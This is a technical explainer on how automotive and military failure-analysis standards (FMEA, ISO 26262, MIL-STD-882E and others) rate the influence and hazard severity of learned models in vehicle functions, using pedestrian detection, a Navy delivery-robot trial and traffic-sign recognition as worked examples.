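# Linking model influence to hazard severity in failure analysis of AI-enabled vehicle functions

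## What a failure analysis rates and what a learned model changes

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a way to work out, before a product ships, how its parts can fail and what each failure would do. A team of engineers goes through the product part by part and scores every failure it can think of. The method dates from 1949 and first appeared in a US military standard. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, according to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022). Cars now also contain learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. These models can give a wrong answer even when nothing has broken.

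Suppose a camera model that detects pedestrians misses someone crossing the road. In one car, the model only triggers a warning, and the driver does the braking. In a second, the model and a radar can each trigger the automatic brakes. In a third, which has no driver, the model's output alone determines whether the car brakes. The worst outcome in all three is that the car hits the person, so severity, a rating of how bad the harm could be whatever its likelihood, is the same. The cars differ in the model's influence, which is how far the vehicle's behaviour depends on the model's output, given the other sensors, software and people that could correct it.

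Most people would want the model in a driverless car to receive the most safety work. The standard automotive methods can lead to that result, but none of them scores a model's influence directly, as a US military scheme does for software. Influence affects the analysis only through other ratings, and sometimes not at all.

### One row of an FMEA

The method centers on a worksheet. Each row traces one chain from a cause, through a failure mode (a specific way a component or function can fail), to an effect. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (Shefa and Topcu, 2025) describes the usual order of work. Engineers list what the system has to do, then how each function could fail, the causes, the effects both locally and at higher levels of the system, and finally the scores and countermeasures. A row for the car with camera and radar might look like this:

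| Column | Entry for the camera model |
|---|---|
| Function | Report every pedestrian in the car's path early enough for the car to stop |
| Failure mode | Misses a pedestrian |
| Cause | Too few training images of people in dark clothing at night |
| Local effect | The braking function receives an object list without the pedestrian |
| Vehicle effect | The car brakes late or not at all and hits the pedestrian |
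| Prevention control | A minimum share of night scenes in the training data |
| Detection control | Tests on fresh night images, then with dummies on a track |
| Scores | Severity 10, occurrence 5, detection 4 |

Whether something counts as a cause, a failure mode or an effect depends on which step in the causal chain the team is analysing. The people who assemble the training data would treat the shortage of night images as a failure mode, and the people who build the brakes would treat the missed pedestrian as a cause.

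Each score runs from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Occurrence rates how often the cause arises despite the prevention controls. Detection rates how likely the team is to find the problem before customers get the car, and a high score means a poor chance. The traditional summary is the risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Here that gives 10 × 5 × 4 = 200, on a scale that ends at 1,000.

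The radar has no obvious place in the row. A team could mention it under the vehicle effect, or list it as a prevention control and lower the occurrence score, since Balboena Bregalda (2023), in *FMEA application to ensure cybersecurity*, counts redundant parts among the prevention measures. Either way, the model's influence is hidden in a score meant to rate something else. Shefa and Topcu found that FMEA does not capture the combined effect of several failures, so the worksheet may also have no row for a camera missing the pedestrian in the same second that the radar filters out the echo as clutter.

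### From the risk priority number to Action Priority

Multiplying the three scores gives them equal weight, so failures of very different severity can tie. In Barsalou's example, a threat to life with severity 10, occurrence 6 and detection 2 comes to 120, and so does a problem customers barely notice, with severity 2, occurrence 6 and detection 10.

In June 2019 the US Automotive Industry Action Group and the German car industry association, VDA, replaced their separate manuals with a joint handbook. AIAG (2019) and VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) both state that it dropped the risk priority number in favour of Action Priority, a rating that ranks the urgency of action rather than measuring risk. Engineers now look up the three scores in a table instead of multiplying them. The table gives the most weight to severity, less to occurrence and the least to detection, and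 rates each row High, Medium or Low. Barsalou's two tied rows are rated High and Low. On a High row the team must improve its controls or justify in writing why the present ones are enough. On a Medium row it should do one or the other, and on a Low row it need not do either.

For failures that endanger people, only the top block of the table matters.

| Severity 9–10 | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
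|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence 8–10 | High | High | High | High |
| Occurrence 6–7 | High | High | High | High |
| Occurrence 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| Occurrence 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Occurrence 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The camera row, with occurrence 5 and detection 4, is rated High. If the team had scored occurrence at 3, the row would be rated Low and require no action. So when severity is at the top of the scale, the rating depends heavily on the occurrence score, which is hard to defend for a learned model.

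The new rating can also reduce work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of scores and found 3,199 rated High, against 5,141 with a risk priority number of 100 or more, a common threshold for action. The simulation spread the scores evenly from 1 to 10, but scores in real worksheets won't be spread that way, so a company's actual reduction could be quite different. Since its 2021 revision, the parallel American standard J1739, SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), has let users choose between the new rating and the risk priority number.

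### Rating the monitor

The detection score in an ordinary design FMEA covers tests before release, not whether the car itself catches the error on the road. The 2019 handbook therefore added a supplement for monitoring and system response, FMEA-MSR. It keeps the severity score and replaces the other two with frequency, which rates how often the fault arises in use, and monitoring, which rates how well the car or its driver notices the fault and responds. Quality Training Portal's *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs* adds that the supplement has its own Action Priority table, and that a design without monitoring and response components doesn't need the analysis.

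A working monitor changes the failure chain. If the radar detects the pedestrian the camera missed and the car brakes hard, the effect is an abrupt stop, which is much milder than a collision. The worksheet records both the original and the mitigated effect. According to the engineering-software company Ansys, the rating uses the mitigated effect's severity when the monitoring score is 1, the best possible.

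The score depends largely on timing. In its corrections to the handbook, AIAG (2020) set monitoring at 10, "not effective", wherever detection and response together take longer than the fault tolerant time interval. This interval is the shortest time the faulty behaviour can last before a hazardous event if no safety mechanism intervenes. As a rough example, a car at 50 km/h covers 40 metres in just under three seconds and needs about 12 metres to stop under hard braking (8 m/s²). If the pedestrian is 40 metres ahead when the camera misses them, the radar check has about two seconds to detect the error and start the brakes.

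Of all the scores in the FMEA family, the monitoring score comes closest to measuring model influence. It takes the driver into account, since the middle score of 5 covers cases in which the automated system or the driver can respond in time in very many operating conditions. But it rates one fault at a time and assumes that the fault produces something noticeable. Simple electronics can detect that a camera with a broken cable delivers no picture, but a model that misses a pedestrian still delivers a normal-looking object list with one entry missing. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025) acknowledges the general limitation that FMEA-MSR works from known operating states and cannot find risks that come from unknown ones.

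### Risk classes under ISO 26262

FMEA starts from the parts and works upwards. ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, prescribes a companion method, hazard analysis and risk assessment, that starts from the whole vehicle. VDA describes how engineers define the function and its boundaries, then ask which malfunctions could create a hazard (a potential source of harm at the vehicle level, such as unintended braking). They then classify each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure could cause harm, and controllability is how well the driver or others can avoid the harm once the hazard occurs.

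| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | – | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple to control |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
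| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Together, the classes determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). Risks too low for an ASIL are rated QM, for quality management, meaning the developer's normal quality process is enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm, 2026) reproduces the full table.

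| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

A shortcut to the rating is to add the three class numbers: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM. One step of exposure or controllability therefore counts as much as one step of severity, and a potentially fatal hazard can be rated QM if the situation is rare enough and drivers can normally cope. Abbaspour and colleagues, for example, rate unintended airbag deployment D, some kinds of unintended braking C, and the loss of both rear lights A.

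In the table, the missed pedestrian has severity S3 and an assumed exposure of E3. The result is ASIL A if an attentive driver can easily brake without the warning (C1), and ASIL C if nobody is at the wheel (C3). Controllability therefore reflects the human share of influence, and Abbaspour and colleagues expect some systems to move to higher ASILs as automation leaves drivers less able to help.

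According to VDA, the hazard analysis needs only a description of the function at vehicle level, not a system or software architecture. A driverless car with two sensors therefore gets the same ASIL for the same hazard as one with a single camera. The architecture becomes relevant after the analysis. The team first writes a safety goal for the hazard, and the requirements derived from that goal inherit its ASIL, as Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) explain in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. ASIL decomposition then allows two sufficiently independent elements to share a requirement, each at a lower ASIL.

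The level determines how much safety work follows. In the edition that Salay and colleagues studied, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation (a controlled fallback to reduced service) for software at levels C and D, but independent parallel redundancy only at D.

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

All of this concerns malfunctions. A fault is something broken or wrongly built, such as a cracked solder joint or a bug in the code that reads the camera. The camera model in the example might miss a person in dark clothing even though its hardware works and its code runs as written. Such a miss comes from a functional insufficiency, which is a limit of specification or performance that can cause a hazard without a fault. It usually has no effect until a triggering condition, such as glare from a low sun, leads to hazardous behaviour. An FMEA worksheet can list the broken cable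 and the glare under the same failure mode, "misses a pedestrian", but they fall under different standards.

ISO 21448 covers the insufficiencies, under the name safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), along with foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. Developers describe what the function should do, search for scenarios in which a working system would behave unsafely, reduce the risk (for example, by redundancy, plausibility checks or narrower operating conditions) and then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The threshold for considering a hazard is much lower than for assigning an ASIL. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, a hazard needs further assessment whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, however rare the exposure. (Their paper has "or" in one place, but "and" makes more sense because a hazard that hurts nobody, or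 that anyone can avoid, hardly needs assessing.) A hazard rated S1 and C1 is always QM under ISO 26262 but still needs further assessment under ISO 21448. VDA complains that the standard offers no way to rank the risks it identifies. Abbaspour and colleagues describe something closer to a pass/fail criterion, for example that the function should be no riskier than a competent human driver, which developers break down into measurable test targets for each class of scenario.

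ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), tailors ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 for their insufficiencies. It mainly adds a causal model of how errors arise in an AI system, a way to derive safety requirements for the system, and guidance on data, testing, safety analysis and measures once the car is on the road. It leaves hazard and risk analysis to the two older standards, so it has no severity scale of its own. It also has no influence scale. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a general technical report on AI and functional safety, has a related idea, sorting AI systems into usage levels according to the task they perform, but ISO/PAS 8800 does not explicitly use those levels. Developers are to apply ISO/PAS 8800 wherever they can foresee allocating safety requirements to the AI. ISO already lists the document as due for revision.

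### What changes when the component is learned

In 2017, before these two documents existed, Salay and colleagues concluded that machine learning brings no new failure modes. A learned component fails by giving an incorrect output for some input, as most software does, so they saw no need for a different failure analysis. That seems right for the failure-mode column, but machine learning causes problems in the columns around it.

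The function column is supposed to hold a specification, but there is no complete specification for pedestrian recognition. People and the model both learn the category largely from examples. The model's training set serves as the specification and is necessarily incomplete. Salay and colleagues suggest a partial rule, that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, which would filter out some false alarms. But an engineer couldn't use a list of such rules to decide whether the model should have recognised a person crouching behind a pushchair, and the worksheet can only cover deviations from a function that somebody has described.

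Occurrence is hard to rate for a different reason. VDA points out, in discussing several methods, that conventional software has no reliable failure statistics. A learned model does have an error rate, which its developers measure on test data, but the model makes these errors even when it is working normally. No repair brings the rate to zero, and Salay and colleagues conclude that designers must assume the component will periodically fail. They doubt that more or better training data alone could make the rate acceptable at a high ASIL, so they would require fault tolerance around the model, such as a second pedestrian recogniser with a different design and different training data. In the terms used here, this lowers each model's influence without changing its error rate.

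The measured rate is also only an estimate, and it depends on the mix of conditions in the test data. Training sets tend to under-represent dangerous situations because these are rare, so the model may well perform worst where an error does the most harm. Suppose a model misses 0.5 percent of pedestrians by day and 5.5 percent by night. On a test set with one night scene in ten, its average miss rate is 1 percent. A team that scores occurrence from this average understates the night-time rate more than fivefold, and in the Action Priority table a drop of two points in occurrence was enough to change High to Low. The team would do better to rate night-time misses in a separate row.

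## The US military index that combines severity with software control

An error rate that depends so heavily on the test data is a poor basis for deciding how much safety work a model needs. The US military had a similar problem with ordinary software. Engineers using its standard for managing hazards in systems from trucks to missiles, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012), rate hardware risk from severity and probability. According to the standard, historical data cannot provide a probability of failure for software because most programs serve a single application. Engineers therefore combine severity with the degree of control the software has over the hardware.

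The result is the software criticality index, which runs from 1 (the most safety work required) to 5 (none required). Criticality here means severity combined with influence, which is measured by how much control the software has.

### Five categories of control

The first step is to put each software function into one of five software control categories. The standard defines these categories in general terms, so the vehicle examples below are illustrations.

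| Category | What the software does | Vehicle example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, and nothing else can detect an error and step in before the accident | A driverless car brakes for pedestrians on the output of one model |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in; or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | A learned cruise control sets the speed, and a separate emergency brake can override it; or an alarm tells the driver to take the wheel at once |
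| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another controller must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant and independent protection for each hazardous condition | A parking model proposes a path, a separate controller releases it, and two independent sets of sensors can stop the car |
| 4 Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but avoiding an accident does not require the operator to act on it | A camera model shows the current speed limit on the dashboard |
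| 5 No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous hardware and supplies no safety-related information | A voice assistant chooses music |

Severity has four levels. Catastrophic covers possible death, permanent total disability or a financial loss of at least $10 million. Critical covers permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put at least three people in hospital. Marginal covers injuries that lead to at least one lost working day, and Negligible covers injuries that lead to none. Each of the three lower levels also has a range of financial loss and environmental damage.

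The software safety criticality matrix then gives the index.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When someone could die, software control categories 1 and 2 lead to the same index, and the required work first decreases at category 3. A safety mechanism that has time to intervene but covers only some of the errors therefore doesn't reduce that work.

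Each index value has a level of rigour, the set of analysis and test tasks that the developer has to complete.

| Index | Required analysis | Required testing | Risk on record if the tasks are incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth, safety-specific | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth, safety-specific | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth, safety-specific | Medium |
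| 4 | None | Safety-specific | Low |
| 5 | None | None | Not a safety matter |

For an index of 1, the High risk in the last column applies only if the team skips any of the tasks. The programme manager must then either pay for the skipped tasks or prepare a formal acceptance of High risk. A representative of the future users has to agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk. If the team completes the tasks, the findings go into the ordinary risk assessment for the whole system, which takes probability into account, unlike the index.

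The index does not include the probability of failure. A pedestrian detector that misses one person in twenty gets the same value as one that misses one in a million, if both have the same control over the same brakes. It also leaves out exposure, so a car that drives only on motorways, where pedestrians are rare, gets no better value. Retraining the model cannot improve its index. That requires a design change that gives the model less control or makes the worst outcome milder, such as a walking-pace speed limit.

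Unlike the Action Priority table, the index has the advantage that a team cannot reduce its assurance work with an optimistic error rate. In the table, lowering the occurrence score from 5 to 3 turned a High row into a Low one. A team using the index can still reduce its work by choosing an optimistic control category, and the categories leave considerable room for interpretation.

### The missed pedestrian in three cars

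In all three cars from the earlier example, missing a pedestrian could kill someone, so the severity is Catastrophic. The driverless car clearly belongs in category 1, so it gets index 1.

In the second car, the camera model and a radar can each trigger the brakes. The radar could put the car in category 3, with index 2, but that category requires redundant, independent protection for each hazardous condition. If the radar fails to detect people who stand next to parked cars, category 2 fits better, because its notes describe systems in which other mechanisms "can partially mitigate" the problem. The index is then 1 again. The definition of category 3 also calls for a person or another controller to complete the software's command. The camera model commands the brakes directly, and a strict assessor could refuse category 3 for that reason alone.

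The car that only warns its driver is the hardest to classify, although its model has the least control. A warning that the driver must obey immediately matches the second part of category 2, in which a failure or delay of the display will "allow, or fail to prevent" the accident. That gives index 1, the same as for the driverless car. Category 4, which would give index 3, is for information that requires no action to avoid an accident. Here someone has to brake, even if a team argues that an attentive driver is already watching the road and doesn't depend on the warning. Category 3 doesn't fit neatly either, because it calls for several redundant mechanisms and the driver is only one.

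| Car | Plausible categories | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Model warns, driver brakes | 2, 3 or 4 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Model or radar triggers the brakes | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
| Model alone determines braking | 1 | 1 |

A model's control category also depends on the hazard. In the second car, either sensor can apply the brakes, so the radar protects against a missed pedestrian but not against the camera model reporting a pedestrian who isn't there. In that case, the car brakes hard on a clear road, and the driver behind may run into it. The model is therefore in category 1 or 2 for unintended braking. If the engineers change the system so that both sensors must agree before it brakes, the radar guards against false alarms, but a miss by either sensor prevents braking. If a model contributes to several hazards, the strictest index should determine how much safety work it gets.

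The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives teams part of the method they need. Engineers break the system into functions, work out what happens when each one fails, map the safety-significant functions onto the software architecture, and only then assign an index to each software function. This at least prevents a team from giving "the AI" a single rating.

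Assessors may also disagree because the notes to the first two categories mix control with complexity. Category 1 includes complex functions with interacting parallel processors and many interfaces, while category 2 assumes moderate complexity and either no parallel processing or few interfaces. Neural networks usually run on highly parallel chips, so one assessor might choose category 1 because of the chip and another category 2 because of a working safety mechanism. The choice doesn't change the index for a Catastrophic hazard, but for a Critical one it decides between index 1 and index 2. Teams would probably agree more often if each rating named the hazard, the mechanism that is supposed to catch the error, and the time that mechanism has to act.

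### A Navy trial with delivery robots

Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, applied the index to learned software for the US Navy. They invented a delivery system with parts based on real naval research. Two pickup trucks carry two walking robots part of the way to a recipient. The robots continue on foot, following GPS waypoints from a trained mission planner. At a certain distance from the recipient, a switching function transfers navigation to a convolutional neural network, a type of model that recognises patterns in images. The network was trained on synthetic pictures to recognise the recipient's side profile in colour and infrared images. Some passers-by look very similar to the recipient.

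The packages are hazardous, so handing one to the wrong person counts as a Catastrophic accident. The image network can cause this by misidentifying someone. A second learned function, which adjusts the robots' speed and direction so that they arrive together, can also cause it. If one robot is late, the recipient leaves, and the late robot may give its package to somebody else. The timing function therefore has the same severity as the recognition function, although it seems harmless on its own.

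Nagy and colleagues found that severity, control category and index are assigned the same way for learned functions as for ordinary code. A learned function in category 1 or 2 with a Catastrophic hazard gets index 1, whose required tasks include analysis of the code. In practice, this analysis includes modified condition/decision coverage or an equivalent, meaning tests which show that each condition in a branching decision can change the outcome by itself. Nagy and colleagues concluded, however, that completing the full set of tasks would likely be impossible for a learned function.

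A neural network's code mostly performs the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a few images can exercise nearly all of it. What the network recognises depends on the numbers it learned in training, which a reviewer can't read as rules. Testing every possible image isn't feasible.

Their advice is to reduce the model's control. For a Catastrophic hazard, category 3 is the lowest that software can reach while it still controls hazardous hardware or supplies safety-critical information, and they recommend it as the goal. The analysis worksheet gets three new columns for this purpose:

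1. The team checks whether the function is learned in the relevant sense. It scores a point if the developers built it from approximations such as simulated data, and another if the training examples are only a sample of the cases it will meet. One point is enough for further questions.
2. The team explains why ordinary code could not do the job.
3. The team justifies any autonomy. It documents whether a human or conventional technology could check the model, and if neither can, it records the model's expected success rate, the source of its training data and whether outsiders will review them.

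The trial shows how well the paperwork works for learned functions, but it shows little about how safe such robots would be. When Nagy and colleagues published, the designs were complete but the team was still building the software, so they had no field results to compare with the ratings.

Even in theory, category 3 solves only part of the problem, because moving from index 1 to index 2 removes the code analysis but still requires the developer to analyse the requirements, architecture and design. The Navy team lists as an open question what it would mean to analyse the architecture, design or code of a neural network that its developers barely understand. The requirements analysis has a similar gap because, as the previous section explained, pedestrian recognition doesn't have a complete specification.

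The other option is to replace the impossible tasks. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes later guidelines by Nagy that contain fourteen tasks for learned functions. The tasks cover requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing, and which ones apply depends on the confidence the project needs. Each task is a set of questions that developers answer to assess the function's safety and reliability. These tasks fill the gap in the level of rigour, but answering questions about training data provides much weaker evidence than tracing every branch of a program.

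### Redundant channels and human reviewers

The advice to add redundancy depends on the second channel being independent, and two learned models can easily fail together. Take the camera model from the previous section, which misses 0.5 percent of pedestrians by day and 5.5 percent by night, or 1 percent on average when one scene in ten is at night. Suppose engineers add a second camera model with the same rates. Multiplying the averages suggests that both miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. Day and night have to be calculated separately, however:

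0.9 × 0.005² + 0.1 × 0.055² = 0.000325

That is about once in 3,100 encounters, three times as often, and once in 330 at night. These figures still assume that the two models' misses are unrelated within each condition. If both models were trained on the same images, they will often miss the same person, and the true rate will be higher.

Radar is a better sensor to pair with a camera because darkness doesn't affect it. But the two channels can still share a weak point. If a single program merges the camera and radar data and filters out objects it classifies as implausible, one error there can discard a pedestrian that both sensors detected. The analysis therefore has to trace each channel through to the brakes.

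In the Navy's scenario, a keypad on which the recipient types a code before the robot releases the package would add a lot of independence, while a second image network trained on the same synthetic pictures would add little. The keypad's software would also be simple enough for a complete code analysis.

The other remedy Nagy and colleagues suggest is a human reviewer, but the standard's definitions limit how much this can achieve. Software whose display requires an operator to act immediately is in category 2, so having a person respond to the model's alarm leaves the index at 1 for a Catastrophic hazard. Category 3 is justified only if the reviewer has enough time and a source of information other than the model.

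Many reviewers have neither. An operator who confirms the robot's recipient from the same infrared picture the model used, with a box already drawn around the face, has little independent evidence to check the model against. Missed detections are even harder to catch, because a reviewer who only approves the model's reports never sees a pedestrian it failed to report. The driver of a car can catch that error only by watching the road as closely as they would without the model.

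Human attention also changes with experience of the system. Green's list of failure modes for an AI system includes operators trusting it too much, losing trust in it and ignoring it. The Department of Defense ranks ways to reduce risk by effectiveness, placing design changes and engineered safety features above warnings, and procedures and training last. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, it advises against relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. So a reviewer should lower a model's control category only if the team can show that operators notice the model's errors in time, ideally in trials with deliberately planted errors.

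### The unfinished revision

The 2012 standard contains no guidance on machine learning. In January 2021 the Air Force's materiel command drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F. According to Green, its cover letter pointed out that software hazard analysis had long assumed that software was deterministic, and called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". The draft included machine learning in the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors. Its planned AI criticality matrix and AI criticality index were still under development.

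The following month, the Pentagon decided to set up a working group to consider whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt a civilian one. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that the group identified 31 possible replacements and found only one worth a full evaluation, SAE International's GEIA-STD-0010. The group rejected that standard too, partly because it gave too little guidance on analysing hazards that involve hardware, software and people.

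An amendment, Change 1, followed on 27 September 2023 to add the protection of civilians. None of the changes that Hales lists affects the software tables. In *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that the group had found 62 gaps in the standard and was still working through them. If the group recommended a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approved it, the Air Force would prepare 882F in increments, and 882G would come after that.

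There is little sign that 882F is close. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Engineering* page, which already uses the department's new name, Department of War, still lists the update as a task for the working group. A supplement that the U.S. Air Force issued on 1 May 2026 for its Arnold test centre still builds on Change 1 and treats Serious software risk as High. For a learned function at that centre, moving from index 1 to index 2 would shorten the list of tasks, but leaving any of the remaining tasks incomplete would still count as High risk.

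### Influence in other standards

Medical regulators use a pair of ratings that looks very similar. These are model influence and decision consequence, from ASME V&V 40, a 2018 American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for computer models of medical devices. Model influence is how much the model contributes to a decision compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the harm would be if the decision were wrong. Together they form the model risk, which determines how much proof of the model's credibility the developer needs.

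The US Food and Drug Administration adopted the same two factors in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug development. In one of its hypothetical cases, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose. Both factors are rated high, and the resulting model risk is also high.

Like the military index, the medical version combines influence with severity and leaves out the error rate. But it rates the model's influence on a decision, which need not be one the product makes in use. Suppose a carmaker uses a simulation to show that its automatic brakes are safe. The simulation has no control over the car on the road, but its model influence is high if its results replace most of the track tests. The medical definition would also suit the warning-only car, because it compares the model directly with the driver's own view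 of the road. However, it has no fixed categories for this comparison, so it leaves even more to the assessor's judgment.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), sorts AI by its final impact on a safety-related system. The vehicle examples are again illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Vehicle example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | A pedestrian model triggers the brakes |
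| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but cannot make its decisions | A model looks for signs of a failing brake sensor |
| B1 | Helps only in development, and the resulting function can decide automatically | An AI tool generates part of the braking software |
| B2 | Helps only in development, and the resulting function cannot decide automatically | An AI tool helps to write a diagnostic function |
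| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned cruise control follows too closely, so the emergency brake has to step in more often |
| D | Lies outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A model recommends music |

These levels cover development tools and indirect effects, which have no military category of their own. They distinguish less finely between systems with different redundancy. The pedestrian model is at A1 both in the driverless car and in the car with a radar, because it can trigger braking automatically in both. The report treats redundancy, diversity and supervising functions separately, as ways to control the risk. A planned technical specification with the same main title, described in BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, would also cover conventional safety functions that keep a system with AI safe.

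TR 5469 also pairs influence with a factor other than severity, the class of AI technology, which depends on how far developers can show that the technology meets existing safety standards. In the easiest class, they can apply those standards directly. In the middle class, they can't fully do so, but they can identify the properties the AI needs and methods to achieve them. In the hardest class, they can't do even that. This classification would have exposed the Navy's difficulty at the outset, because a neural network and a short conventional program with the same degree of control would be in different classes. A separate hazard analysis still has to determine the severity of the harm.

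ISO 26262 has no influence rating, but its rules for passing down an ASIL have a similar effect. Requirements inherit the ASIL of their safety goal, and a component that must meet several requirements normally takes the highest level among them. A camera model that contributes to an ASIL C goal starts at ASIL C, regardless of how many other sensors the car has.

Decomposition can then lower that level, in these combinations:

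| Original level | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |
| A | A and QM |

If QM counts as 0 and levels A to D count as 1 to 4, each pair adds up to the original level, so decomposition moves safety work from one element to the other. The military matrix has no such rule. Two channels could each be placed in category 3 because the other exists, which would reduce the work for both. But ISO 26262 can lower the requirements on the learned model much further. In the driverless car, whose missed-pedestrian hazard was ASIL C, the camera model could drop to QM if the radar met the full ASIL C. Under the military matrix, a category 3 model with a Catastrophic hazard would still be at index 2.

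The two schemes' risk levels do not correspond directly, so comparing them level by level would be a mistake, but the schemes may still complement each other. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), an SAE paper, applies the automotive standard to military systems because the military standard gives little detail on specific measures for each level of risk.

Under decomposition, each element must satisfy the original requirement by itself, so the radar would have to detect every pedestrian the requirement covers without help from the camera. Carmakers use learned camera models largely because simpler sensors can't do that reliably. The team must also show that no common cause can defeat both elements. Two copies of the same software generally fail that test because they contain the same mistakes.

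Unintended braking is a more promising candidate. When only the camera model reports an obstacle, a short conventional program can limit how hard and how long the car brakes, without needing to recognise a pedestrian. But the limit also weakens the braking when the camera is right and the radar has missed someone.

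## Listing the failure modes of a driving feature's learned components

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of a learned model, the team lists the ways the model's output can be wrong and then works out what the car would do in each case. The team has to specify a wrong output before it can judge the model's influence or a safeguard such as a cap on braking force.

Engineers usually build the list of failure modes from a few generic types. The AIAG-VDA handbook has seven, and *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) examines whether these still work when a component is learned.

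### An eighth failure mode for traffic sign recognition

The test case is an adaptive cruise control that obeys speed limit signs. A camera films the road, and a neural network finds the signs, classifies them and tracks them from image to image. The network outputs the new speed limit and the distance to where that limit starts, which the cruise control uses to adjust the car's speed.

Distance is continuous, while the speed limit is categorical, with a fixed set of possible values. Campean and colleagues use this difference to decide which failure modes apply to each output. They also add an eighth type, early function, to the handbook's seven. The entries below are illustrative.

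| Failure mode | Speed limit | Distance to the start of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No function | Misses the sign | Gives no distance |
| Partial function | Reads 120 as 60 | Gives too short a distance |
| Degraded function | Does not apply | Error grows as the camera slips out of alignment |
| Intermittent function | Limit comes and goes from image to image | Distance is missing in some images |
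| Unintended function | Reports a limit where there is no sign | Gives the distance to a sign that does not exist |
| Exceeding function | Does not apply | Gives too long a distance |
| Delayed function | Reports the limit after the car has passed the sign | Gives a distance that is already out of date |
| Early function | Reports the limit too soon | Gives the distance before the cruise control can use it |

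Two types do not apply to the speed limit because a category is either right or wrong. Campean and colleagues count any incorrect limit as a partial function, which puts two opposite errors under one heading. The worksheet needs a separate row for each, because reading 120 as 60 makes the car slow down for no reason, while reading 60 as 120 makes it speed.

There are practical reasons for the eighth type. Engineers could already file an early signal under unintended function, but a separate entry reminds them to consider it and makes two teams less likely to file the same event differently. Late signals are harder to classify. For a categorical output, a delay that the system can compensate for might count as intermittent function and a long one as no function. Campean and colleagues want the specification to state both a target time and grades of delay. They advise against classifying delays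 by their consequences, because engineers who think about effects while they are still listing failure modes may judge those effects less fairly.

Their analysis ends with the list of failure modes, and they leave the effects as the next step. For the row "reads 120 as 60", suppose the car is travelling at 120 km/h and the sign is 50 metres ahead. To reach 60 km/h by the sign, the cruise control would have to brake at about 8 m/s², nearly as hard as a car can. The hazard is unintended braking, and the worst effect is a rear-end collision. Campean and colleagues report that owners of existing systems complain about harsh braking when the system wrongly detects a low limit.

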